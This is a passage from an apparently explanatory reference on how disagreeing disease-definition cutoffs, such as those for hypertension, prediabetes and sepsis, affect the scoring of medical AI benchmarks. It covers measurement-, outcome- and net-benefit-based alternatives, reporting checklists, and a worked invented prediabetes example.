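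Another objection is that patients want a plain answer and may find two labels confusing or worrying. A short answer that states its assumption will serve some users better, so the second reply in the table earns most of the credit. The rubric should not require answers to survey guidelines from around the world, and if the user's country is known, there is no reason to mention other countries' guidelines.

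Researchers could use Google's 731 pairs to test how models behave when the location is missing. They would remove the country and any local clues from each case, then record whether a model gives the American answer, gives the international one or explains that they differ. They would also have to rewrite the answer keys, because each key now lists the other edition's recommendation as something to avoid. That is fair when the country is known, but when it isn't, a model could lose marks for describing both. BMJ's licence prevents Google from releasing the cases, but Google's researchers have published their prompts, so others could build a similar set from guidelines that are free to use.

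## Can the label be replaced by a measurement, an outcome or a probability?

A rubric that recognises two guidelines still scores a model on the label it gives a condition. Benchmark builders could instead score the model's estimate of the measurement, its prediction of later harm, its agreement with a range of experts, or the decisions that would follow from its output. All four make scores less dependent on a committee's cutoff, but each requires another value judgment.

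### Predicting the measurement

The simplest replacement for a label is the measurement it is based on. For example, a model that reads a watch's pulse signal would estimate systolic pressure, and the benchmark would compare the estimate with a cuff reading. The usual score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the two in mmHg. If the model estimates 131 for someone whose cuff reading is 134, the error is 3 mmHg under both American and European guidelines, and stays the same if either guideline is revised.

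Statisticians have long objected to splitting continuous measurements into two groups. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) reports that splitting a variable at its median reduces a study's statistical power as much as discarding a third of its data. In a model of the liver disease primary biliary cirrhosis, bilirubin explained 31% more of the variation between patients as a continuous measurement than when split at the median. The loss can be quite small with four or five categories, so a benchmark that grades severity loses less information than one with a yes-or-no answer key.

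Altman and Royston were writing about clinical research, but scoring a model against a yes-or-no key loses information in a similar way. Under the European cutoff, a model that estimates 139 for a person at 141 is penalised as much as one that estimates 110 for a person at 180, because both have missed a case.

The error in mmHg has the opposite weakness, because it ignores where on the scale a mistake happens. Suppose two people have systolic pressures of 110 and 139. One model estimates 115 and 139, and another estimates 110 and 144. Both models have a mean error of 2.5 mmHg. But 110 and 115 are both normal under either guideline, whereas with an estimate of 144 the second person would be diagnosed with hypertension under the European one.

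A model with no skill can also have a fairly low average error. In the smartwatch dataset of 9,427 people described earlier, systolic pressure averages 127 mmHg with a standard deviation of 15.7. A model that ignored the pulse signal and predicted 127 for everyone would predict a reading above 130 for nobody, but its average error would be about 12.5 mmHg if the readings follow a normal curve.

A builder can give extra weight to errors near the blood pressures at which doctors start treatment, but must then decide which pressures those are and whether underestimates are worse than overestimates. Squaring the errors is a common alternative that doesn't require choosing a pressure, but it still involves a judgment, since it treats one error of 10 mmHg as being as bad as four errors of 5 mmHg. The builder also has to choose what to measure, such as fasting glucose or HbA1c for diabetes.

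*Clinical dichotomania* (Llewelyn, 2023) argues that splitting measurements at a cutoff also harms patients, because it exaggerates how much treatment would help people just past the cutoff. Its example is a trial of irbesartan, a blood pressure drug, in people with diabetes who had albumin in their urine, a possible sign of kidney damage. The diagnosis started at 20 micrograms of albumin per minute, and the trial's patients ranged from 20 to 200. Within two years, 15.3% of the control group developed kidney disease, compared with 5.3% of patients on the higher dose. By these averages, doctors would have to treat ten people to prevent one case.

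For a patient at 40 micrograms, however, Llewelyn's fitted curves give risks of 6.2% without the drug and 2.3% with it, so doctors would have to treat about 25 such patients to prevent one case. The table shows his estimates of the effects of moving the cutoff.

| Cutoff (micrograms per minute) | People treated to prevent one case, at the cutoff | Current patients who would lose the diagnosis | Highest two-year risk left untreated |
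|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 5% |
| 40 | 25 | 36% | 6% |
| 60 | 17 | 57% | 9% |
| 80 | 11 | 72% | 15% |

Llewelyn suggests that the 36% of patients with levels between 20 and 40 are overdiagnosed, because few well-informed people would accept treatment in that range. This is a guess about what patients would choose, and the curves are based on only 30 cases of kidney disease in the control group.

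The researchers also defined kidney disease by a cutoff on the same measurement. They counted patients as having it if their albumin rose above 200 and by at least 30%. Someone who started at 25 needed an eightfold rise within two years, while someone who started at 180 only had to reach 234. Part of the low risk near the diagnostic cutoff therefore comes from how the researchers defined the disease.

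### Predicting later harm

A benchmark can avoid that problem by using an event such as a stroke as the outcome to predict. Its builders follow people for, say, ten years and record who has a stroke. They then check whether the model gave those people higher risk scores than the rest, and whether about 10% of the people it put at 10% risk had a stroke. Neither check uses the blood pressure cutoff for diagnosing hypertension.

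The disputed line can still affect the result when a benchmark asks for the probability of an outcome, because doctors use the line to decide whom to treat. Among the irbesartan trial's patients who started above 80 micrograms, 20 of 62 in the control group developed kidney disease (32%), compared with 19 of 111 who took the drug at either dose (17%). If a model correctly predicts a 32% risk without treatment, but a hospital treats all such patients, only 17% will develop the disease and the model will seem to overstate the risk almost twofold. Testing the model only on untreated patients doesn't fully solve this, since doctors usually have reasons for leaving someone untreated. A benchmark builder could ask for the risk under current care instead, but the right answer would then change whenever a guideline changed who gets the drug.

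Outcomes can also help show whether people benefit from getting the label, which no answer key addresses. Economists have studied this by comparing patients just above a cutoff with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. People with an HbA1c of 6.4% and 6.5% have nearly the same health, and neither they nor their doctors can easily manipulate the blood test. If their care and health later differ, the diagnosis is the likely cause.

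*What Difference Does a Diagnosis Make?* (Alalouf, Miller and Wherry, 2021) compared patients whose first HbA1c test was just above or just below the 6.5% cutoff for diabetes, using up to six years of later records from a large US insurer. More than a quarter of patients whose first test was in the diabetic range were within 0.1 percentage points of the cutoff. Those just above it were 11 percentage points more likely to be diagnosed with diabetes within a year than those just below. A diagnosis at the cutoff added about $1,097 a year in spending on diabetes care, and the increase lasted all six years.

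The health benefits were much less clear. Blood sugar improved in the first year. In the version published in the *American Journal of Health Economics*, Alalouf and colleagues report no statistically significant improvement after that, and for some years they can rule out an improvement. Cholesterol and mortality did not change significantly, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a meaningful effect. The comparison also becomes harder over time because many people who start below the cutoff are diagnosed later. Six years may be too short to see the complications that early treatment is meant to prevent.

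Diagnoses of diabetic eye disease, nerve damage and kidney disease were more common above the 6.5% cutoff than below it. Alalouf and colleagues think this is probably because doctors screen people with diabetes more intensively. If a benchmark used recorded eye disease as its outcome, people just above the cutoff would appear to suffer more harm than people just below it, and a model could score higher by learning where the cutoff is.

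Crossing a cutoff can improve health when it brings effective help. Lemp, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *Quasi-experimental evaluation of a nationwide diabetes prevention programme*, used records from about a fifth of England's primary care practices to compare people on either side of the HbA1c threshold for referral to a lifestyle programme. Referral lowered HbA1c and excess weight. Relias Media's *Lifestyle Interventions and HbA1c in Prediabetic Patients* gives the average fall in HbA1c as 0.85 mmol/mol, or about 0.08 percentage points, which is small. It also reports a significant increase in type 2 diabetes diagnoses, perhaps because doctors tested referred patients more often. A benchmark that used later diabetes diagnoses as its outcome could make this programme look harmful.

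Studies from other countries have found different effects. According to Alalouf and colleagues, Japanese patients above a prediabetes threshold had slightly more doctor visits and spending but no better health. In Korea, people above a "high risk" threshold were more likely to take diabetes drugs and lost some weight, but the weight loss seemed to fade after three or four years. So the value of a label depends partly on what a health system does for the people who get it.

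Replacing the label with an outcome also requires someone to choose which harm to count. The 6.5% HbA1c cutoff for diabetes is based on eye damage. The International Expert Committee grouped HbA1c results in steps of half a percentage point and found that moderate eye damage became noticeably more common from 6.5%. It also wrote that the risk of diabetes does not clearly begin at any specific level. A committee that gave more weight to another harm might have chosen a different cutoff.

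The label itself may do harm. *Sick and depressed?* reports more diagnoses of depression among people with an HbA1c just above 6.5% than among people just below. In *The borderline effect for diabetes*, 260 survey participants judged an HbA1c of 5.7%, which counts as prediabetes in the United States, to be significantly riskier than 5.6%. They saw no significant difference in risk between 5.5% and 5.6%, or between 5.7% and 5.8%. Among 8,096 patients, those at 5.7% were also more likely to develop diabetes than those at 5.6%. The label may have changed how people behaved, but more frequent testing could have produced the same pattern.

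Even with good outcome data, a panel would have to decide how much benefit justifies the cost. Alalouf and colleagues estimate that lowering the HbA1c cutoff for diabetes to 6.4% would add at least $2.4 billion a year to US spending, and that raising it to 6.6% would save about $1.8 billion. There is less evidence on the two prediabetes cutoffs, 5.7% and 6.0%. *Glycated Hemoglobin and Prediabetes*, a review of studies on them, found that the direct comparison between the two rests mainly on one group of patients.

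### Matching a range of expert opinion

When no measurement or later event is available, a benchmark builder can keep the experts' disagreement in the answer key. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this for photographs of skin problems. For each case, several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought it might be, out of 419 possibilities. Earlier evaluations had combined these rankings into a single correct answer by giving each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then choosing the condition with the highest total.

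Stutz and colleagues treated the dermatologists' rankings as limited evidence about which conditions were likely. For each case, a statistical model generated 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with those rankings. An AI model's score was the share of these sets in which the most probable condition was among the AI model's top three answers.

In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One AI model included hemangioma but not melanoma in its top three diagnoses, and scored 0.70 under one statistical method and 0.52 under another. A second model included both and scored 1 and 0.99. If the answer key had listed only hemangioma, both models would have been marked fully correct, even though the first had left out melanoma.

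The most likely condition was uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. An AI model's overall accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which of the 1,000 sets the researchers used. The ranking of the four AI models they tested also changed when they required a match with all the leading conditions instead of only the top one.

The scores also depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. With more trust, the generated probabilities stay closer to the dermatologists' rankings, which raises certainty and usually accuracy. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right level of trust from the data, so they reported results for a range of levels.

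*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model to estimate how well an expert would score. If 60% of experts choose the majority label for a case, the model gives another expert a 60% chance of choosing it too. An expert's expected accuracy therefore equals the agreement rate. On 100 cases, an expert has almost no chance of getting 80 or more right if agreement is 60%, but a 99% chance if agreement is 90%.

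They checked this against 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled and three others had then read. The three were right 95% of the time when all five agreed and 63% of the time when the five split three to two, close to the expected 60%.

Averaging scores across easy and disputed cases can make a weak model look as good as a doctor. In spotting medical devices such as tubes and wires, radiologists scored more than 22 points higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 on cases with full agreement. The score combined sensitivity and positive predictive value. On the most disputed cases, the AI models scored slightly higher than the radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

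Both methods suit doubts about individual cases, but they can misrepresent a disagreement between guidelines. Suppose five cardiologists label 100 patients whose systolic pressure averages between 130 and 139, with a diastolic pressure below 80. Three follow the US guideline and two follow the European one, so the majority label is "hypertension" for every patient, with 60% agreement. The coin model predicts that another cardiologist will match about 60 of the 100 labels. But a cardiologist who consistently applies one guideline will match all 100 if it is the US guideline and none if it is the European one.

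The prediction fails because the model assumes that an expert's answer for one patient is independent of their answers for other patients. Stutz and colleagues make the related assumption that the dermatologists' opinions on a case are independent once the underlying probabilities are known. Neither assumption holds for doctors who follow a shared rule.

Choosing the experts also means choosing the definition. Five American cardiologists would probably agree on every patient, but if half the panel came from Europe, the same patients' diagnoses would look highly uncertain. Recording which guideline each expert uses would reveal the pattern, but the builder would then have two answer keys, which are more informative than a blend of them.

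### Counting the value of decisions

Net benefit scores the decisions that a model's output would lead to. Let *p* be the risk at which someone would act, *n* the number of people tested, and TP and FP the numbers of true and false positives:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the formula with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Suppose a surgeon would choose more extensive surgery if that risk is at least 10%. At exactly 10%, nine out of ten operations would be on benign tumours, so the surgeon is willing to accept nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer. The formula therefore counts each false positive as a ninth of a true positive. This weight compares burden and benefit in the same way as the earlier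 formula for a justified cutoff.

Of 894 women, 434 had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the women with cancer and 164 women with benign tumours. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44. The net benefit would be 0.43 if every woman had extensive surgery and 0 if none did. The model's advantage over extensive surgery for everyone is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra false alarms.

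Clinicians from different countries suggested values of *p* from 5% to 40%. A value of 5% means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and 40% means accepting 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit across the whole range so readers can find the result for the value they consider reasonable.

They advise against plain accuracy, partly because it can fall when a model's probabilities improve. The ovarian model's probabilities were too low on average, and correcting them lowered its accuracy at the 10% threshold. Net benefit is designed so that wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score higher than the correct ones.

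The formula still needs a label for who is a case, and Apple's hypertension alert shows how much the choice of label matters. The table uses the counts given earlier to calculate the alert's net benefit per 1,000 people under two definitions of a case. Here, acting means having someone check their blood pressure properly with a cuff.

| Policy | US cutoff, *p* = 10% | European home cutoff, *p* = 10% | US cutoff, *p* = 50% | European home cutoff, *p* = 50% |
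|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check people the watch alerts | 123 | 70 | 76 | −20 |
| Check everyone | 238 | 56 | −372 | −698 |
| Check no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *p* at 10%, checking everyone is clearly best under the US definition, but checking only the people the watch alerts is slightly better under the European one, even though the alerts and the weight on false alarms are the same. With *p* at 50%, a false alarm cancels out a true alert, so the watch's net benefit equals its accuracy minus the accuracy of a watch that never alerts. Scoring by accuracy therefore amounts to choosing a *p* of 50%, which seems far too high for deciding whether to use a cuff.

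Using the same *p* for both definitions also assumes that every case is equally worth finding, however far past the cutoff it is. The US cutoff adds people with milder hypertension, and finding one of them may be worth less than finding someone with very high blood pressure. If it is worth half as much, the weight on a false alarm relative to finding a milder case should double from 1/9 to 2/9, which corresponds to a *p* of about 18%.

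### From a diagnosis to a risk

A model can also report a patient's risk of harm instead of the most likely diagnosis. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) uses an invented patient with chest discomfort to show how reporting only the diagnosis can hide that risk. The harm in this example is death or cardiac arrest within 30 days.

| Possible cause | Probability for this patient | Risk of harm with this cause | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
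|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |

A benchmark that scores only the top diagnosis would reward the answer "reflux", which carries a 0.1% risk, even though the patient has a 30% chance of a serious cause. Multiplying the probability of each diagnosis by its risk and adding the results gives an overall risk of 5.57%, more than fifty times the risk for reflux. The method comes from Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who replied to Rudner.

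The same calculation can conflict with a category defined by risk. Breast radiologists use the category "probably benign" for findings with at most about a 2% chance of cancer. Humpherys and Jones imagine a model that gives a scan a 70% probability of belonging in this category and a 30% probability of belonging in the next one up. If the cancer risks in the two categories are 1% and 6%, the scan's overall risk is 2.5%, which is above the limit for the more probable category. They do not conclude that the scan belongs in the higher category, and they note that modest errors in the assumed risks could bring the figure below 2%.

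The calculation gives the patient's true risk only if the model's probabilities are right and, once the diagnosis is known, nothing else about the patient affects the risk. Hypertension often fails the second condition, because the category includes people with systolic pressures of 131 and 180, and people aged 35 and 75. Applying one average risk to all of them would repeat the mistake that Llewelyn describes. For blood pressure, it makes more sense to predict the risk directly from the measurement, age and other facts.

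Humpherys and Jones use only hypothetical numbers, so they establish the mathematics but don't show that patients benefit. The risks also assume that patients receive a fixed pattern of care. Someone still has to decide which harms to include, over what period, and how high the risk must be before acting.

### Treatment, insurance and regulation

Critics of categories mostly accept that decisions require them. Altman and Royston say that labels such as "hypertensive" are helpful in clinical practice. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, calls categories necessary for decisions but unnecessary for statistical analysis. Llewelyn also accepts a yes-or-no diagnosis when it leads to a decision about treatment, though he wants the cutoff to reflect what informed patients would choose.

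A probability still needs a cutoff when the decision is yes or no, such as whether a patient takes a drug, an insurer pays for a scan or a regulator clears a device. Humpherys and Jones give the example of an insurer that covers a scan for chest pain if the 30-day risk is at least 2%. Their patient qualifies with a risk of 5.57%, but a computer rule that uses only the diagnosis code for reflux would deny coverage. Under their proposal, the risk replaces the diagnosis, but the insurer would still have to justify a cutoff and fix it in advance so that others could audit its decisions.

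A cutoff for a decision doesn't have to match the cutoff for a diagnosis. A doctor could reasonably check someone's blood pressure with a cuff at a 10% chance of hypertension, but start drugs only at a certain risk of stroke. Separate cutoffs would fit each decision better, but they would be harder for doctors to remember and for patients to understand. A shared diagnosis also lets hospitals, researchers and health agencies count the same people, as long as they use the same definition.

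Another reason to keep some tests of whether a model assigns the right category is that the category itself affects how much care people get, as Alalouf and colleagues found. If a model that fills in US medical records estimates an HbA1c of 6.4% when the true value is 6.5%, its error is only 0.1 percentage points, but the patient's diabetes may go undiagnosed.

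## How should an evaluation report and vary the cutoff?

A benchmark that scores categories should state whose definition it uses and how the scores would change under a different one. Existing checklists for medical research largely cover the definition but do not require comparing scores across definitions.

### What the reporting rules require

The EQUATOR Network, which promotes better reporting of health research, publishes *The STARD reporting checklist*, which contains the 30 items of STARD 2015. Researchers following it must describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to replicate it and, if alternatives exist, explain why they chose it. They must define and justify its cutoffs, and distinguish the cutoffs they set in advance from exploratory ones. They must also cross-tabulate the test's results against those of the reference standard.

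A study can comply with all of this without showing how much its results depend on the cutoff. Researchers could write that they defined prediabetes as a fasting glucose of 100–125 mg/dL, following the ADA, and print a two-by-two table. No item requires results at a second reference cutoff. The item on how accuracy varies covers only analyses that researchers chose to run. Another item requires the distribution of severity among cases. The equivalent item for non-cases covers only their other diagnoses, so a reader cannot tell how many of them were just below the cutoff.

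*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to 40 items. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study plan that follows the new guideline item by item, 14 items were added and four were revised. The item on reference standard cutoffs was not revised, and it has its old wording in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a copy that one research team filled in for its own study.

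Several of the additions would still help someone who wanted to move a cutoff. They cover who labelled the data, whether the condition is distributed as it would be among the intended users, what restrictions apply to reusing the data, and whether the model's outputs are available for later evaluation. But a checklist can't guarantee that anyone will share, and the team that filled in the copy left the line on data availability blank.

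The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for prediction models, requires researchers to define the outcome (often called a label in machine learning), explain how and when they assessed it, and give their reasons for choosing it. But the outcome items do not mention cutoffs, guideline dates or alternative definitions. Researchers must also describe the people who assessed the outcome if the assessment required subjective interpretation. Applying a fixed limit of 100 mg/dL requires none, so this item does not cover the panel that chose the limit.

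These rules set a minimum, and researchers can do more. Dutta and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and also scored their sepsis model under three definitions.

All three checklists are for research papers, but people often download a benchmark without reading its paper. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, propose that designers fill in a "BenchmarkCard" to accompany the data. In their example, a language model diagnosed 95% of doctor-written cases correctly, but patients who consulted it identified their condition only 34% of the time. The card would record assumptions such as who writes the questions and whether the model gets more than one turn. Raman and colleagues do not discuss disease definitions, but the card would be a sensible place to record one.

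### What guideline panels are supposed to check

Guideline panels have a checklist for deciding whether to change a disease definition, a decision that comes before any benchmark. Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*, found no earlier guidance for panels considering such a change. Their working group had 13 members, including some from the World Health Organization and the Guidelines International Network. They developed the checklist's eight items from a literature review that identified 12 possible issues, and illustrated them with a proposed change to the definition of gestational diabetes.

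The left column of the table paraphrases their items. The right column is an inference about what a benchmark designer could take from each.

| Question for a guideline panel | Question for a benchmark designer |
|---|---|
| How do the old and new definitions differ? | Which test, cutoff and guideline does each answer key use? |
| How many people does the change affect? | What share of the test set changes label? |
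| What prompted the change? | Why did the main answer key change? |
| How well does each definition predict important outcomes? | What later happened to the people whose label changes? |
| How repeatable is the new definition? | How many people would cross the line on a second measurement? |
| How much do the newly labelled people benefit? | What evidence of benefit did the panel cite? |
| How much does the change harm them? | What evidence of harm did the panel cite, if any? |
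| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Which judgment does the main cutoff adopt? |

The fifth item also covers accuracy. According to a note on the checklist, however, panels often cannot estimate a definition's accuracy because they have no reference standard to compare it with, and a benchmark uses the definition itself as the reference standard.

Sanders, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset*, show what the checklist can uncover. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association changed one criterion for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in its diagnostic manual. Symptoms now had to appear before age 12 instead of 7, and those early symptoms no longer had to cause impairment. The committee estimated the effect from a single study of 2,322 British twins, in which 66 children met the old age limit and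 two more met the new one, which suggested that prevalence would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

But the twin study tested only the change in age. Sanders and colleagues found no evidence on how many children would qualify once impairment was no longer necessary, and no study of what happened to children who met only the new criterion. Neither of the two treatment studies the committee considered had an untreated control group. A benchmark designer can make a similar mistake by changing only part of a definition, such as moving the systolic cutoff for hypertension but not the diastolic one.

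The checklist's results have also been controversial. *Reforming disease definitions* (Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers who applied it to the 2017 hypertension definition concluded that some high-risk people would benefit, but most of the newly diagnosed could only be harmed. That judgment predates the studies behind the 2025 US guideline. Doust and colleagues presented the checklist as a first step and asked other groups to pilot it.

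### Seven steps

The procedure below combines these sources with the arithmetic from earlier sections. Each step includes its basis, and "inference" marks this reference's own proposals.

1. Name the definition, the body that issued it, its year, the country it serves and the test it uses. STARD requires the definition and the reasons for choosing it. The year and country are an inference. *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* supplies a reason to record the test: a disease can change through its formal definition, through new tests, or through a shift in the threshold that doctors apply without stating it.
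2. Keep each person's measurement next to the label, with repeat readings listed separately. This is an inference. Without the measurements, nobody can relabel the data exactly.
3. Before scoring any model, fix a short list of cutoffs. STARD separates cutoffs chosen in advance from exploratory ones. Taking every cutoff from a current or superseded guideline is an inference, and it stops a builder from inventing a convenient number. Two or three will often do, such as 130/80 and 140/90 for blood pressure.
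4. At each cutoff, report the prevalence, the scores and their confidence intervals. Doust and colleagues include the number of people affected, and STARD requires the intervals. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, recommend reporting performance over the range of thresholds that matter to clinicians. They mean operating points, so applying their advice to label cutoffs is an inference.
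5. Report the reclassified group separately, including its size, the share that each model flags and any later outcomes. This adapts the focus of Doust and colleagues on people whom only the new definition covers.
6. State whether the models rank in the same order at every cutoff. Cohen and colleagues did this for three starting times of sepsis. Making it a routine part of a report is an inference.
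7. Date the answer key, keep the models' outputs, and rescore them when a guideline changes. Cabitza and colleagues warn that diagnostic criteria change over time, and STARD-AI has an item on storing outputs. The duty to rescore is an inference.

A model that outputs a risk score is easy to rescore with a different cutoff, because its old outputs remain valid. A language model has to answer again if the question names a guideline, because the right answer depends on which guideline is named. Each cutoff on the list then needs its own version of the question and its own answer key, as in the paired cases that Google's researchers wrote for different countries.

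### A report on an invented prediabetes test

Suppose a hospital wants software that picks out people who should have a fasting glucose test. Two models, A and B, either raise an alert or don't, based on age, weight, blood pressure and family history. The test set contains 1,000 adults without diabetes, each with a fasting glucose result.

The mix of people below is invented but realistic. In *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis*, Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues (2025) calculate from a national survey that 61% of US adults have a fasting glucose of at least 100 mg/dL, 30% at least 110, and 12% at least 126, the cutoff for diabetes. Excluding the 12% at or above that cutoff gives roughly the proportions below.

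The report would begin with its definitions. The main cutoff is the ADA's lower limit for prediabetes, 100 mg/dL (United States, 2003), and the comparison cutoff is the WHO's, 110 mg/dL (international, 2006). The builders fixed both before running either model. The answer key is dated December 2026.

| Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | People | Alerts from model A | Alerts from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
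| Below 100 | 450 | 45 | 90 |
| 100–109 | 350 | 105 | 210 |
| 110–125 | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 450 |

These counts give every score in the next table.

| | Model A, limit 100 | Model B, limit 100 | Model A, limit 110 | Model B, limit 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 55.0% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| Sensitivity | 40.9% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
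| Specificity | 90.0% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 62.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 83.3% | 80.0% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 65.5% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy if no one gets an alert | 45.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The ranking reverses between the two limits. Model B is more accurate by 9 points at the ADA's limit, and model A by 12 points at the WHO's. Chance is unlikely to explain either lead, because the 95% confidence interval extends at most about 5 points either side. Its exact width depends on how often the two models err on the same people.

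The reversal comes entirely from the reclassified group, the 350 people with a glucose of 100–109. Model A alerts 30% of them and model B 60%. The share alerted is the figure to report for this group, because sensitivity and specificity cannot both be calculated when everyone is a case under the ADA's limit and a non-case under the WHO's. A full report would also give AUROC at each limit, which requires the models' risk scores as well as their alerts, to help show whether B separates cases from non-cases better than A or simply alerts at a lower risk score.

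If the hospital had follow-up records, it could also compare how many of the alerted and unalerted people in the group developed diabetes. *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, a review article, recommends evaluating whether a new test detects clinically meaningful abnormalities, not only its sensitivity and specificity. If model B's extra alerts went mostly to people who later developed diabetes, those alerts would be more useful than a score based on the WHO's answer key indicates.

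Accuracy is also a poor guide to which model the hospital should buy. At the WHO's limit, a program that never raised an alert would be more accurate than either model, as happened with the Apple Watch at the European cutoff. Comparing the counts is more useful. Here a false alarm leads to one unnecessary blood test.

| Change of policy | Extra cases found, limit 100 | Extra unnecessary tests, limit 100 | Extra cases found, limit 110 | Extra unnecessary tests, limit 110 |
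|---|---|---|---|---|
| From model A to model B | 135 | 45 | 30 | 150 |
| From model B to testing everyone | 190 | 360 | 50 | 500 |

At the WHO's limit, replacing model A with model B adds five unnecessary tests for each extra case found, and replacing model B with tests for everyone adds ten. A hospital that would accept six should therefore use model B. At the ADA's limit, testing everyone adds fewer than two unnecessary tests per extra case, so the same hospital should test everyone and buy neither model. The choice of limit therefore determines whether this hospital needs a model. Model B is better for it than model A at both limits, even though their ranking by accuracy reverses.

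### One standard definition or several

Cohen and colleagues want clinicians and machine learning researchers to stop varying the definition of sepsis and agree on one "gold-standard" definition that a computer can apply to hospital records. They also recommend publishing the code behind every label. In their data, the number of intensive care admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on when sepsis was said to begin. If each paper chooses its own definition, readers cannot tell whether a model scored higher because it is better or because its labels were easier to predict.

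Dutta and colleagues call for "standardized, multidefinition evaluations" because each definition of sepsis has its own use. For example, a proposed national measure of hospital deaths is now based on the ASE. The definitions also select different patients. In their study, 21.9% of SEP-1 cases died in hospital, compared with 18.7% of ASE cases. A hospital that wants to improve its SEP-1 quality results needs to know how a model performs under SEP-1, even if researchers all settle on Sepsis-3.

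A single standard is better when definitions differ by accident. Nobody designed Sepsis-3 to have three starting times, and no agency or group of patients depends on them, so agreeing on one would lose little. Cohen and colleagues consider the time of organ deterioration the most clinically meaningful choice for past records, though they stress that their scores are not evidence for any of the three. The 130-or-90 rule for hypertension, which neither guideline supports, is a similar case.

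Using several definitions is better than choosing one when each serves some users best. The ADA's and the WHO's limits for prediabetes reflect different judgments about when a label is justified. If a benchmark committee declared one limit the gold standard, the disagreement would remain but would no longer show in the scores.

Guideline writers face the same choice. In *Proposed framework for unifying disease definitions in guideline development*, Kawtharany, Azzam and colleagues (2025) advise panels to unify conflicting definitions or stratify them (handle each separately) before starting work. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on how best to do this.

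A benchmark can largely serve both researchers comparing algorithms and hospitals choosing a product. Its builders can publish exact code for each definition, so that everyone who uses the WHO's limit applies it the same way, and then score every model under each definition. Researchers would compare scores at the same main cutoff, and a hospital would look up the scores for the cutoff it uses.

### Flattering cutoffs and single rankings

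Reporting several cutoffs gives developers more results to choose from. In the prediabetes test, the maker of model A could truthfully advertise 77% accuracy and the maker of model B 72%, each using the cutoff that favors its model.

Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, reviews a closely related problem. Researchers often choose a test's threshold and measure its accuracy on the same data, which inflates sensitivity and specificity. The proposed safeguards include stating whether the threshold was chosen in advance, justifying it, validating it on independent data and reporting performance at every threshold. According to Arredondo Montero, reviewers who assess studies for bias often wrongly assume that if a study has a threshold, researchers fixed it beforehand.

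The same safeguards work for label cutoffs. With a fixed list of cutoffs and a complete table of results, anyone can see that 77% is model A's better result and that the model trails at the other limit. Reporting only one cutoff would not stop a builder from trying several in private and publishing the most convenient. Even with a fixed list, developers who have already seen the test set can adjust a model's operating point to suit the main cutoff, so the builders would need to keep some labelled cases hidden.

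Leaderboards encourage combining the results into one number, but the ranking can depend on how they are combined. Averaging accuracy over the two cutoffs puts model A first, with 70.0% against 68.5% for model B. Ranking by each model's worse result puts B first, with 65% against 63%. Choosing either rule settles a question that the guidelines leave open, even though both would look neutral on a leaderboard. The average also changes whenever someone adds a third cutoff. Ranking by the main cutoff is clearer, with that cutoff named in the column heading and a mark beside any model whose rank changes at another.

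### When the measurements are missing

Many datasets contain only diagnosis codes, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from releasing exact measurements. Users can rescore a model without exact measurements if the builders sort people into bands with a boundary at every cutoff on the list. Apple's published categories made this possible for its hypertension alert. A hospital could also keep the measurements on its own computers, score the outputs that developers send in, and return only the table.

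If nobody recorded a measurement, or only a clinician's diagnosis survives, the builder can still use a national survey to estimate the most that accuracy could change with the cutoff. According to Tikkinen and colleagues' figures, 31% of US adults have a fasting glucose of at least 100 but below 110 mg/dL. If a benchmark labels a typical sample of US adults for "raised fasting glucose" without saying which of these two cutoffs it used, accuracy could therefore differ by up to 31 percentage points between them. This estimate is less reliable for diagnosis codes, because doctors do not apply a cutoff consistently and patients who get tested differ from the general population.

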